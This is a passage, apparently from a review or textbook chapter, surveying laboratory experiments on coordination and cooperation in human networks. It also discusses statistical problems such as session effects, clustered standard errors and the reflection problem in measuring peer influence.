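How players are connected can affect coordination even when each has the same number of neighbours. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2002) compared closed groups with circles in a game like the stag hunt. People in closed groups of three chose the efficient option more often than people on a circle, though everyone had two neighbours. On a circle, each neighbour also has to match somebody further along, whose choices the player can't see. Giving people on the circle more neighbours made no difference in the long run. People on a lattice chose the efficient option less often than people on a circle with the same number of neighbours.

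In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) placed 18 people on three kinds of network: a ring, a random network, and a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few reach across the group. People had four neighbours on average and played for about 80 rounds. On all three kinds of network, most people hunted stag, and significantly more did so on the small-world networks.

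Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, doubt that difference because it was small and Cassar had only ten runs across the three kinds of network. Their own experiment put 20 people on either a random network or four tight groups of five with a few links between them. Everyone had five neighbours, and hunting stag paid better than hunting hare only if more than two thirds of those neighbours hunted stag. In each of the four sessions, people played on two networks of each kind, with 30 rounds on each network.

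The share of people hunting stag did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. More than 80% hunted stag from the first round, which left little room for network structure to matter. The averages hid a split on two of the eight networks of tight groups, where some groups settled on stag and others on hare.

Antonioni and colleagues chose the payoffs because simulated players who always gave the best reply to their neighbours' last choices behaved very differently on the two networks. The participants did not follow that rule, and when the researchers programmed the simulated players to respond as the participants had, the difference disappeared. Researchers can still use simulations to check whether an experiment may miss an effect. In *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, outcomes differed between networks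 mainly within a narrow range of payoffs, where the efficient choice was only moderately risky.

### Knowing the network

In those experiments, people knew little about the network beyond their own neighbours. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) varied what players knew. In one of their games, an inactive player earns 50 points and an active player earns 33.33 for each active neighbour, so being active earns more only with at least two active neighbours.

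Five people played on one of three networks, and the network changed from round to round. In one network, B, C and D were all linked to each other, while A was linked only to B, and E only to D. In one equilibrium of this network, nobody is active and everyone earns 50. In the other, B, C and D are active and earn 66.7 each. The other two networks each lack one of the links among B, C and D, and their only equilibrium is for nobody to be active.

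When players knew the network and their position, B, C and D were active 74% of the time in the triangle network. In another treatment, players knew only how many neighbours they had and that there was an 80% chance of the triangle network. In the last ten of the 40 rounds, only 4% of people with two neighbours and 15% of people with three were active. When the chance was 95%, activity started at about the same level as under certainty, but only under certainty did it not decline. Charness and colleagues conclude that even a little uncertainty about the network can prevent a group from staying at the better equilibrium. A small doubt can matter because an active player has only 16.7 points to gain and 50 to lose.

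Each treatment had only four separate groups of ten people. Under certainty, one of the four groups also ended up with almost nobody active in the triangle. People had less practice with the triangle under certainty, where it came up in about a third of rounds, than in the 95% treatment, where it came up in nearly all of them.

Denser networks made the better equilibrium easier to reach. If each neighbour is equally likely to be active, being active is worthwhile on average for a player with two neighbours when that chance is at least 75%. The threshold falls to 50% with three neighbours and 37.5% with four. When Charness and colleagues added one link to each five-person network, most people who could gain by being active were active, even without knowing the network. They also tested networks of 20 people. Activity faded over time on the sparsest network, but with seven more links, about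 90% of people with two neighbours and nearly everyone with three or more were active. Linking more of a player's neighbours to each other, with the number of links unchanged, had no significant effect. Extra links therefore helped at least partly by changing the expected earnings from each choice, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of the network's shape.

In another game, players had full information and still chose an inferior equilibrium. Each player earned 100 points if they or a neighbour were active, and active players lost 50 points. In the triangle network, everyone earns the 100 points if only B and E are active, for a net total of 400. Groups instead settled on A, C and E being active, for a net total of 350. If one of those three stops, only that person loses out. If B stops when only B and E are active, A and C lose their benefit too.

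### Colouring a network

Some coordination problems require neighbours to differ, as when nearby radio stations need different channels. Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, asked groups of 38 students to choose colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. Students could change colour at any time for up to five minutes, and had only as many colours as the network required. Each student earned $5 if the group found a solution.

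Four of the six networks were rings, three of them with added links. The other two grew by preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links. Groups solved 31 of 38 trials. One column of the table includes unsolved trials as 300 seconds, and the other excludes them.

| Network | Colours | Trials solved | Average time, all trials | Average time, solved trials |
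|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 113 s |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 121 s |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 66 s |
| Ring with two highly connected people | 2 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 41 s |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per newcomer | 3 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 59 s |
| Preferential attachment, 3 links per newcomer | 4 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 82 s |

Kearns and colleagues found that the preferential attachment networks were harder than the rings, though that conclusion depends on the time limit. Groups often failed on the preferential attachment networks, but those that succeeded finished faster than groups on the plain ring. If a researcher reports only an average time that counts failed groups at the time limit, readers can't tell whether groups were slow or stuck.

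The ranking also depended on what students could see. Some saw only their neighbours' colours, and others saw the whole network. Seeing the whole network helped on the rings, where there are only two solutions and people could tell which one the group was approaching. On the preferential attachment networks, all four groups with the full view failed, while six of the eight with a local view succeeded. Using only the full view would have made these networks look almost impossible, while the gap would have been much smaller with local views alone. The networks also needed different numbers of colours, so the pattern of links may not be the only reason for the difference.

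*Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, 2010) compared colouring with consensus, in which everyone must choose the same colour. Both tasks used the same 18 networks of 36 people. The researchers started with a chain of six groups of six, with everyone in a group linked to each other, then moved some or all of these links to random people, which shortened the distances across the network. Everyone earned $2 if all 36 people succeeded within three minutes.

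Groups solved all 18 colouring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games. Moving more links made consensus faster and colouring slower, so a network that is good for one kind of coordination can be bad for another. In the consensus games on tightly grouped networks, each group of six quickly agreed internally, and a contest between two or three colours took up most of the time. If the researchers had stopped those games after a minute and counted matching neighbours, they might have reported a success before the whole network had agreed.

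The colouring result does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, where extra links made rings easier to colour. That experiment added links while keeping two colours, whereas Judd and colleagues moved links around. Players always received the minimum number of colours needed, so they had fewer to use once the groups of six were broken up. The same 36 students played every game, so the games are not independent observations.

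### Naming a face

In both colouring experiments, most players had a reason to care whether the whole group succeeded. Centola and Baronchelli (2015) removed that reason in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. In each round, two people typed a name for a pictured face without seeing each other's answer. Each gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not, though no one's total could fall below zero. They then learned only each other's answer. Players did not know how many people were playing or how many neighbours they had, so they could not aim for agreement across the group.

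Groups of 24 people played on a ring or a random network, with four neighbours each, or in a mixed population where anyone could meet anyone. On the ring, some groups were matching names half the time by round 4, but success never passed 75% in 25 rounds, and no name reached more than 45% of the group. The random networks gave similar results. In the mixed populations, people matched less often at first, but everyone was using the same name by about round 22. The same thing happened in mixed populations of 48 and 96.

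The ring seemed to coordinate people better in the first few rounds, but not over the whole experiment. People in the random network also had four fixed neighbours, but those neighbours were rarely linked to each other. That network didn't reach agreement either, so clustering can't be the main obstacle. Over 25 rounds, a person with four neighbours meets each about six times, while a person in a mixed population of 24 meets each of the others about once. Repeated meetings let pairs settle on a name before the rest of the group has influenced them. The experiment can't separate the effect of having few partners from that of meeting them often, or show whether the fixed networks would have agreed after several hundred rounds.

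*Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* (Priniski, Linford and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,040 people in 26 runs of 20, 50 or 100. Participants read about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, then played 40 rounds either in a mixed population or on a ring where each person had four neighbours. Some named a face, and others wrote a hashtag for the disaster. Each match earned one point, and the top scorer received $10.

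With names, the share of people giving the most common answer grew much faster in the mixed populations. With hashtags, the mixed populations were still ahead, but by less, and they agreed more slowly than they did with names. To find out why, Priniski and colleagues classified each choice as a new answer, a repeat of the player's own last answer, a copy of the partner's last answer, or a return to something from earlier rounds. People naming a face soon stopped trying new names, and by the end about 80% were repeating an answer, compared with about 50% in the hashtag task. People readily adopt a partner's name for a face because one name is as good as another, but a hashtag has to fit what they know about the event, and they kept looking for a better one. The network affected how people's choices developed in the naming task but had no visible effect on this in the hashtag task.

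The content of the hashtags did depend on the network. Mixed populations wrote more about the causes of the disaster, and people on rings wrote more about its effects. The tests for this difference treat people in the same run as independent, although they had influenced each other for 40 rounds, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent participants. The participants were university students in the runs of 100 and people recruited online in the smaller runs, so differences between group sizes could come from the type of participant.

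Full agreement may not last, either. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied groups in which a minority tried to replace an established convention. Once the minority reached a critical size, it consistently succeeded. An experiment that stops as soon as everyone agrees can measure how fast a convention forms but not how easily people would abandon it.

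## Networks that players can change

On a dynamic network, players can rewire, meaning they can cut a link to a defector and form new links. Rewiring usually raises cooperation, but it changes several things at once, which makes the reason harder to identify.

### A round with rewiring

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, recruited nearly 800 people online to play in groups of about 20. At the start, the computer linked 20% of all possible pairs, which gave each player about four neighbours. Each round then had three steps:

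1. Players chose to cooperate or defect, with one choice for all neighbours. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100.
2. Players saw their own earnings and each neighbour's choice, but not their neighbours' earnings.
3. The computer drew some pairs at random and picked one member of each. That player learned what the other had just done and could cut the link between them or, if there was none, make one. Everyone then learned how many people had cut links with them and how many had made new ones.

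After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Cooperation declined on fixed networks, on networks that the computer reshuffled every round, and on networks where 10% of pairs could be rewired. It stayed high only where 30% of pairs could be rewired. Players there tended to cut links with defectors and make links with cooperators. According to *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, which reanalyses the data, people mostly added links at first, and from about the fifth round they made and broke links equally often.

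### Rate, consent and the value of a link

The rewiring rate controls how soon a player can respond to a defector by leaving. Experimenters measure it in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. A group of 20 has 190 possible pairs, so a rate of 10% gives 19 offers per round, about one per player, and a rate of 30% gives nearly three per player. But the computer chooses whom each offer concerns, and it may not be the neighbour a player wants to leave.

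In Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, players chose which links to change. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds, starting with five neighbours each. Every one, three or six rounds, each player could make one, three or five changes. Anyone could cut a link alone, but a new link needed the other player's consent, and a rejected proposal still used up a change. Players saw up to five past choices by each person in the group.

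One change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly. That is about a third of the number of rewiring opportunities that had failed to raise cooperation in the 2011 experiment. The difference suggests that choosing the partner matters a great deal, although the two games also differed in payoffs and in what players knew. When players could make changes every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. More frequent changes raised cooperation further, but with diminishing gains.

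Adding the same number of points to every cell of the payoff matrix does not change anyone's incentives on a fixed network, but it can determine whether a link is worth having when players can cut links. A player usually earns nothing from a missing link, so the table compares the payoff from each kind of link with zero.

| Payoffs per link | Cooperator linked to a cooperator | Cooperator linked to a defector | Defector linked to a defector |
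|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, 2011 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, first version | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, second version | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Standard matrix | 40 | 12 | 25 |

With the standard payoff matrix, a cooperator earns 12 points even from a link to a defector, so cutting the link would reduce her earnings. In Wang and colleagues' first version, a cooperator who could make one change could save 1 point by cutting a link to a defector or gain 4 by adding a link to a cooperator. Only 10% of changes were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals when they could make changes every round.

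In the second version, players gain more by cutting off a defector than by adding a cooperator. The share of cuts rose to 22%, and in seven of the nine games with rewiring, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Payoffs may not fully explain why cuts were rare in the first version. When players could make three or five changes per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by round 4. With almost no links left to add, players no longer gave up a better change by cutting one, but cooperators who met defectors still tended to defect rather than cut the link.

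### Can a network change too fast?

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested nine rewiring rates, from 0% to 100% of pairs per round. The 1,529 participants played in 90 networks averaging 17 people, with ten networks for each rate. The payoffs and the random offers were the same as in the 2011 experiment. Players did not know that the game would last 15 rounds.

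About 65% of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best at a rewiring rate of 70% and declined more at lower and higher rates. Shirado and colleagues explain this by comparing how fast cooperators cut links with defectors and how fast defectors made new ones. Early on, people accepted almost any link, even with a defector. At low rates, cooperators gained links with defectors faster than they cut them. At 100%, defectors formed new links with cooperators in later rounds faster than cooperators could cut them. Cooperators ended up cutting more of these links than defectors made only at rates between 70% and 90%.

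Cooperators surrounded by defectors often switched to defection. A cooperator had an even chance of switching when about 42% of their neighbours cooperated, while a defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when 86% did. A link between a cooperator and a defector was therefore more likely to turn the cooperator into a defector than the reverse.

Defectors could keep reconnecting with cooperators because new links did not need both players' consent. Suppose the computer picks every pair in every round, every defector wants links with cooperators, and every cooperator refuses them. In each mixed pair, the computer lets the defector decide half the time, so a cooperator is linked to half the defectors on average after every round, however many she has just cut off. If new links needed both players' consent, she would lose half of her remaining links to defectors each round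 and gain none. The consent requirement may be why Wang and colleagues saw no harm from frequent changes.

The same calculation leads to one half at any rate above zero, but more slowly when the rate is low. One-sided linking therefore cannot by itself produce a peak at 70%, and the peak must depend on how people used their offers. Its exact position is also uncertain, because at a rate of 30% cooperation declined in this experiment but held steady in the 2011 one, despite the same payoffs. Shirado and colleagues emphasize the rise and fall more than the figure of 70%.

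### What a costly link does

Experimenters can also slow rewiring by charging for it. Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2014), in *Costs for switching partners reduce network dynamics but not cooperative behaviour*, had 400 German students play 30 rounds in groups of ten. Each student had up to three partners and chose whether to cooperate with each one separately. Mutual cooperation paid 25 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 40, and cooperating with a defector cost 10. Mutual defection and having no partner both paid nothing.

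Partners never changed on the fixed networks. In the other three treatments, either player could end a partnership after any round, and the computer assigned a new partner at random. The new link was free in one treatment and cost 10 or 50 cents in the others. People cut fewer links when new ones cost more, and only 2.5% when they cost 50 cents. Cooperation was still about 20% higher than on the fixed networks, and it did not differ significantly between the three treatments.

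Bednarik and colleagues conclude that people cooperate mainly because a partner could leave, whether or not anyone does. But the high cost of new links also made exclusion a harsher punishment. With free links, someone who exploits a partner for 40 cents and gets dropped can do the same to the next one. If a new link costs 50 cents, exploiting the new partner once loses 10 cents overall. The charge discouraged players from cutting links and made being cut more expensive, and these two effects may have offset each other.

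### Three explanations at once

Players may cooperate more for several reasons when they can choose their neighbours, and experiments that compare a fixed network with a changeable one introduce all of these reasons at once.

| Explanation | Why cooperation rises | How a design can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of exclusion | Players cooperate to keep their neighbours | Make some links impossible to cut |
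| Sorting | Cooperators end up linked to each other, so fewer of them give up | Make changes so costly that few people make them |
| Reputation | Players cooperate so that strangers will want to link with them | Hide how possible partners have behaved |

Sorting can also raise the measured cooperation rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose 16 people always cooperate, four always defect, and everyone chooses separately for each of four neighbours. Then 80% of choices are cooperative. If rewiring leaves each defector with one neighbour while cooperators still have four, 64 of 68 choices (94%) are cooperative. Counting each person once would still give 80%.

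In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) tried to separate the effects of reputation and rewiring in an experiment with 2,675 people. They varied whether links could change, what players knew about others' past behaviour, and whether the network began with tight clusters. A Northwestern University summary describes 1,979 online workers randomly assigned to 16 conditions. Changeable networks produced high cooperation even when players knew nothing about reputations. Cooperation was just as high on fixed networks where players could treat each neighbour individually.

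Other experiments do not support the idea that changeable links help mainly by letting players punish a defector without hurting anyone else, a possible explanation if defecting against one neighbour works as well as leaving him. Bednarik and colleagues' students chose separately for each partner on the fixed networks too, and still cooperated less there. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* also reports more cooperation when players could break links, in games where they played independently with each partner.

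By contrast, José Cuesta and colleagues concluded that reputation is what really fosters cooperation. In their 2015 experiment, summarised in BIFI's *Dynamic Networks & Reputation*, people played a prisoner's dilemma on a network they could change. When players could see a longer record of past actions, cooperators linked more with each other and kept those links for longer. Players seemed to judge each other by a weighted average of the last action and the share of cooperative actions in the past. If the two count equally, a player who cooperated in the first four of five rounds and defected in the last scores 0.4, while one who cooperated only in the last scores 0.6.

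Both findings could be right, because hiding reputations removes only what players know about strangers. Players still find out when a neighbour defects and can end the link, so the threat of exclusion remains. Reputation then helps players choose new partners. How players get the information may also matter. *Know Thy Neighbor*, an experiment on changeable networks, reports that charging players for information about others can hurt cooperation.

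*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) tested the prediction that the threat of exclusion makes even selfish people cooperate. The experimenters classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then placed them in networks of one type or an equal mix. In both kinds of network, letting players change their links raised cooperation among prosocial people but had no significant effect among egoists. Egoists linked only to other egoists may have had few cooperative neighbours to lose, but that cannot explain the result in the mixed networks. The threat of exclusion alone therefore does not seem to be enough to make selfish people cooperate.

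Letting players change neighbours does not always increase cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), players changed neighbours by moving around a grid, and this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating defectors. On a grid, a player who moves away from a defector may also have to leave cooperators behind, whereas a player who cuts a link loses only that neighbour.

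### Fixed and changeable links together

Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, studied networks in which players could change only some of their links. Their 334 students formed 20 groups, and each group played 12 rounds on a fixed network, 12 on a changeable one and 12 on a mixed one, in random order. In the mixed networks, a random half of the starting links were fixed, and players knew which. Players chose whether to cooperate with each neighbour separately. After every third round, they could replace one changeable link if the new partner agreed. In ten groups, players choosing a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated. The table shows cooperation in the last three rounds.

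| Network | Reputations hidden | Reputations shown |
|---|---|---|
| All links changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Mixed | 86% | 90% |
| All links fixed | 70% | 73% |

In the mixed networks, people cooperated 88.5% of the time on changeable links and 81.1% on fixed ones. Sorting could explain that gap, since people could replace bad partners only on changeable links. But people also cooperated more on fixed links in the mixed networks than on links in the fully fixed networks. Nobody could cut either kind, so neither sorting of those links nor the threat of losing them can explain this second difference.

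The difference was about as large when reputations were hidden, which suggests that players were not cooperating on fixed links mainly to look good to possible new partners. Harrell and colleagues conclude that cooperation spilled over from changeable links to fixed ones. Cooperation rose on both kinds of link after each chance to cut a link, and people who had just lost a neighbour cooperated more in the next round.

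The effect of reputation is less clear than it looks in the table. Cooperation was significantly higher in the groups that saw reputations. But the gap was three points in the fixed phase, when players never saw reputations, and this was not significantly different from the gaps in the other phases. Part of the apparent effect could therefore come from differences between the two sets of groups, or from habits that players carried over between phases.

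### Why similar neighbours do not prove influence

On a network that players can change, cooperators may have cooperative neighbours because they chose them. Suppose ten people always cooperate and ten always defect, so nobody influences anyone. On a random network, about half of each person's neighbours cooperate. Suppose players then rewire until each cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and each defector has the reverse. Behaviour is now strongly correlated between neighbours, even though no one has changed how they play.

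Looking at changes over time helps to show whether neighbours influence a player, because a neighbour's choice in one round comes before the player's choice in the next. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that, where 30% of pairs could be rewired, defectors with more cooperative neighbours were not significantly more likely to start cooperating before round 5, but they were afterwards. The paper suggests that early on, defectors switched to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours did. But a defector who already plans to cooperate may link with cooperators first, and her new neighbours' cooperation would then predict a change it did not cause.

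Losing a neighbour raises the same problem. The Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) reports that defectors in the 2011 experiment were twice as likely to start cooperating after others cut them off. But other players decided whom to cut, perhaps for reasons that also affected what the defectors did next. The computer chose at random which pairs came up for a possible change of link, so a researcher could compare defectors whose links came up with similar defectors whose links did not.

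Decision speed is not randomised. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, reanalysed an experiment by Akihiro Nishi and colleagues in which 1,462 people played in 80 sessions and 30% of pairs were selected for possible rewiring each round. People who took longer to choose were more likely to change their choice in the next round. Taking 2.7 times as long went with 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round for a typical defector and 24% lower odds for a typical cooperator. Faster defectors were more willing to accept new links with anyone, and faster cooperators were less willing to link with defectors.

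Zhu interprets slow decisions as a sign of inner conflict. The analysis adjusts for the round, the number of neighbours, how many of them cooperated, and lasting differences in each person's willingness to cooperate. But it cannot adjust for everything that might make someone both hesitate and change her mind, such as a neighbour's unexpected defection after several cooperative rounds. She may also have chosen that neighbour earlier, so her past decisions can affect both her current situation and how long she thinks about it. Nishi and colleagues randomly assigned starting wealth and whether players could see their neighbours' wealth, but not how long anyone took to decide. Randomly assigned time limits would show whether thinking longer changes what people do, but not whether slow decisions reflect inner conflict.

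## Groups as the unit of analysis

The 1,462 people in the reanalysis of decision speed played in only 80 sessions. Within a session, one person's defection can change what her neighbours do, and then what their neighbours do. An independent observation is a person or group whose behaviour no other unit in the data could have influenced, so that experiment supplies at most 80 of them. The unit depends on how people interact:

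| Form of interaction | Independent observation |
|---|---|
| One-shot game without feedback, simultaneous moves or strategy method | Each person |
| One-shot game with direct response | Each pair |
| Partners matching | Each pair or fixed group |
| Strangers matching, including rotations | Everyone in the pool from which partners come, often the whole session |
| Network, fixed or dynamic | The whole network |

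Even in the first row, only people's choices are independent. Their earnings aren't, because each player's earnings depend on the partner's choice too.

Under strangers matching, a pool of 20 people who play 30 rounds in pairs makes 600 choices but counts as one independent observation. The independent unit is easier to identify when groups stay fixed. In *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior*, a 2026 laboratory study, three citizens in each group dealt repeatedly with the same judge, and a check on the main results treated the 99 fixed groups as the units of analysis.

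### How much information a group carries

People in the same group rarely behave identically, so a group of 20 usually contains more information than one person but less than 20 independent people. The amount of information depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in behaviour that lies between groups. ρ is 0 when people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 when everyone in a group behaves identically.

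With m people in each group, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Grouping multiplies the variance of an average by this factor, compared with the same number of independent people. The term m − 1 appears because each person's behaviour is correlated with that of the m − 1 others in their group.

Suppose 120 people play in six networks of 20 and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so they provide about as much information as 120/4.8 = 25 independent people. If half of them cooperate, the standard error of the cooperation rate (how much it would typically vary if the experiment were repeated) is 10 percentage points. Treating all 120 as independent would give 4.6 points.

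A value of 0.2 is realistic. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, estimated correlations between 0.18 and 0.39 for women in five-person discussion groups. For groups of equal size under the same treatment, they use the formula

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W),

where B is m times the variance of the group averages and W is the average variance within groups. If 4, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 16 people cooperate in six networks of 20, B is 1.30, W is 0.21 and ρ is about 0.21.

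With ρ fixed at 0.2, dividing the same 120 people into more networks would provide more information:

| Arrangement | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 networks of 40 | 8.8 | 14 |
| 6 networks of 20 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 12 networks of 10 | 2.8 | 43 |
| 30 groups of 4 | 1.6 | 75 |

However many people the six networks contained, they could not provide more information than 6/0.2 = 30 independent people. In practice, ρ may also change with group size.

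Even the figure of 25 is too high for a comparison of treatments, because the researcher has to estimate ρ from six networks. With three networks per treatment, there are only 20 ways to assign the six networks to the two treatments. A test that ranks the networks by cooperation therefore can't produce a two-sided p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, even if cooperation is higher in every network under one treatment than in any network under the other.

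### The dispute over session effects

Researchers disagree about whether to treat a whole session as one group when participants change partners every round. Fréchette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, distinguishes two reasons why people in the same session may behave alike. Static session effects come from something that stays constant throughout, such as the person running the session, while dynamic ones come from what happens during play.

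His example of a dynamic effect is a game in which players choose a number from 1 to 7 and their earnings depend on their own choice and the group's median choice. The first-round median differed between the 12 sessions, and in every session the median stayed the same for all ten rounds. By the end, everyone was choosing the median in 11 of the 12 sessions.

Fréchette argues that the usual remedies address only some session effects. Having people play once prevents dynamic effects but not static ones. Rotating partners does not stop players from imitating each other. Averaging all the choices in a session removes the correlation within it, but sessions run by the same assistant may still resemble each other.

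Dividing a session into smaller pools creates more independent observations but can change the behaviour under study. Fréchette simulated players who chose option B if more than 60% of their past partners had chosen it, and option A otherwise. At first, 40% chose B. By the tenth round, nobody chose B in a very large population, 2% did in pools of 16, and 17% did in pools of four. In a small pool, a few early choices can determine what everyone does later.

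Kim (2022), in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, objects to the common practice of clustering standard errors by session. Clustering allows for correlation between choices within the same unit. Kim illustrates the need for it with ten people in two treatments whose average choices barely differ. Copying each person's choice until it appears 50 times reduces the standard error from 0.32 to 0.04 and makes the difference statistically significant. Clustering by person raises the standard error back to 0.30.

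Kim recommends clustering by participant, or by fixed group if there is one, unless the design deliberately creates strong links across the session. On this view, researchers should deal with static effects by randomising the order of sessions and keeping their conditions as similar as possible.

Kim compared the methods by simulating experiments with no real treatment effect, so a correct test should find a significant difference in 5% of them. Each treatment had four sessions of 18 people, who met in random groups of three. Clustering by session found a significant difference in about 10% of experiments, mainly because there were so few sessions. Clustering by participant found one in 1.5% to 13%, depending on how people responded to each other. Participant clustering worked correctly if people ignored what others had done, and did worst if they moved towards their last group's average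 choice.

With eight sessions per treatment, the error rate fell to between 5% and 7% with clustering by session but still reached 13% with clustering by participant. Adding sessions therefore corrects the error rate for session clustering but not for participant clustering. The problem with participant clustering matters particularly in cooperation experiments, because conditional cooperators respond to what others do.

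Fu and colleagues' results also count against Kim's reliance on the researcher's intent. In their simulations of randomly formed groups whose members affected each other, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 83% of the time when they ignored the groups, compared with 92% to 95% when they were clustered by group. Randomly assigning individuals does not remove the need for clustering if those individuals then interact.

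Kim also warns against running many tiny sessions to get more clusters. In a session of 40, someone who plays ten games with random partners has a 28% chance of never meeting the same person twice, but in a session of 16 the chance is only 2%. Fréchette's simulation suggests a similar drawback, so researchers have to weigh the number of independent pools against how closely each resembles a large population.

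The choice of unit can matter a great deal in real data. In their survey of randomly ended games, Dal Bó and Fréchette clustered standard errors by paper, which also allows for correlation within sessions. As robustness checks, they repeated the analysis without clustering, and again with one average per treatment in each paper. The table shows the percentage-point increase in first-round cooperation when the continuation probability rises by 0.1.

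| | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 1.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Standard error, no clustering | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard error, clustered by paper | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Effect using treatment averages (standard error) | 1.6 (0.6) | 4.5 (0.7) | 5.5 (1.6) |

The continuation probability has a significant effect under all three methods, but some other results are less robust. Without clustering, a larger gain from exploiting a cooperator and a larger loss from being exploited both significantly reduce cooperation in supergame 15. Neither effect is significant when the analysis uses the 18 treatment averages.

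Clustering makes more difference in later supergames, possibly because people in the same experiment grow more alike with experience. But fewer papers have data on supergame 15, which could also explain the change.

### Measuring influence between neighbours

Correlation within a group complicates comparisons between treatments, but sometimes it is what the researcher wants to explain. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours who have adjusted to each other over many rounds of a public goods game. Anna gives 3 tokens plus half of what Ben gives, and Ben gives 6 tokens plus half of what Anna gives. Both rules hold only when Anna gives 8 tokens and Ben gives 10.

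A researcher who observes many such pairs might measure influence by comparing partners' contributions. If the starting amounts (3 and 6 here) vary independently and equally widely, people's contributions will be 0.8 tokens higher on average for each extra token their partner gives. This overestimates the true influence of 0.5 because Ben's contribution already includes his response to Anna.

The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. It also makes the effect of what peers do hard to separate from the effect of who they are. *Networks* (2016) gives the example of a student whose study habits may depend on her friends' study habits or on how educated her friends' parents are. Randomly assigning positions prevents people from choosing similar neighbours, but neighbours who influence each other still determine their behaviour jointly, as *Estimation and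 Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) explains.

*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) shows that measuring influence within a group requires variation in peers' behaviour that comes from outside the group. For instance, the experimenter could choose Ben at random to receive a private bonus that raises his starting amount from 6 to 7. His contribution then rises by 1.33 tokens and Anna's by 0.67, and dividing Anna's increase by Ben's gives his true influence on her, 0.5. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, show more generally that randomised treatments avoid the problem. But the bonus must affect Anna only through Ben's contribution. If she knows about it, she may see his extra tokens as less generous.

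Relating Anna's choice to Ben's previous one also helps. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) notes that with repeated observations, the reflection problem concerns only choices made in the same period. But Ben's choice in round 4 may be a response to Anna's in round 3, so if Anna is always generous, her generosity could explain both his choice in round 4 and hers in round 5.

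With random positions, the second round avoids this, because Ben made his first choice before he had seen anything Anna did. Reshuffling neighbours every round extends this advantage to later rounds if the pool is large enough that Anna has rarely affected the new neighbours. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* describes a public goods experiment with random new groups every round. People who happened to meet high contributors gave more in later rounds, and they could not have chosen those partners for being similar.

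Researchers can also use computer players to make preset choices, as Suri and Watts did without telling participants. This gives researchers full control over what neighbours see, but it conflicts with the rule against deception that experimental economists enforce, according to *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008). Announcing the computer players, as Duffy and colleagues did, avoids the deception, but participants then can't be motivated to cooperate by a partner's earnings.

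### Randomisation tests when people affect each other

Interference occurs when one person's outcome depends on how the researcher treats or groups other people. It complicates randomisation tests, which estimate how often a result at least as large as the observed one would arise if the treatment had no effect. In these tests, the researcher repeatedly reassigns the treatment labels using the original random procedure and recalculates the result each time.

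*Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) shows why simple reshuffling fails when the treatment is the kind of partners a person has. Its example is students in dormitory rooms, but the same problem arises in games. Suppose seven people, three of them known free riders, play in two groups of two and one group of three. The researcher wants to know whether having one free-riding partner instead of none changes a person's contributions.

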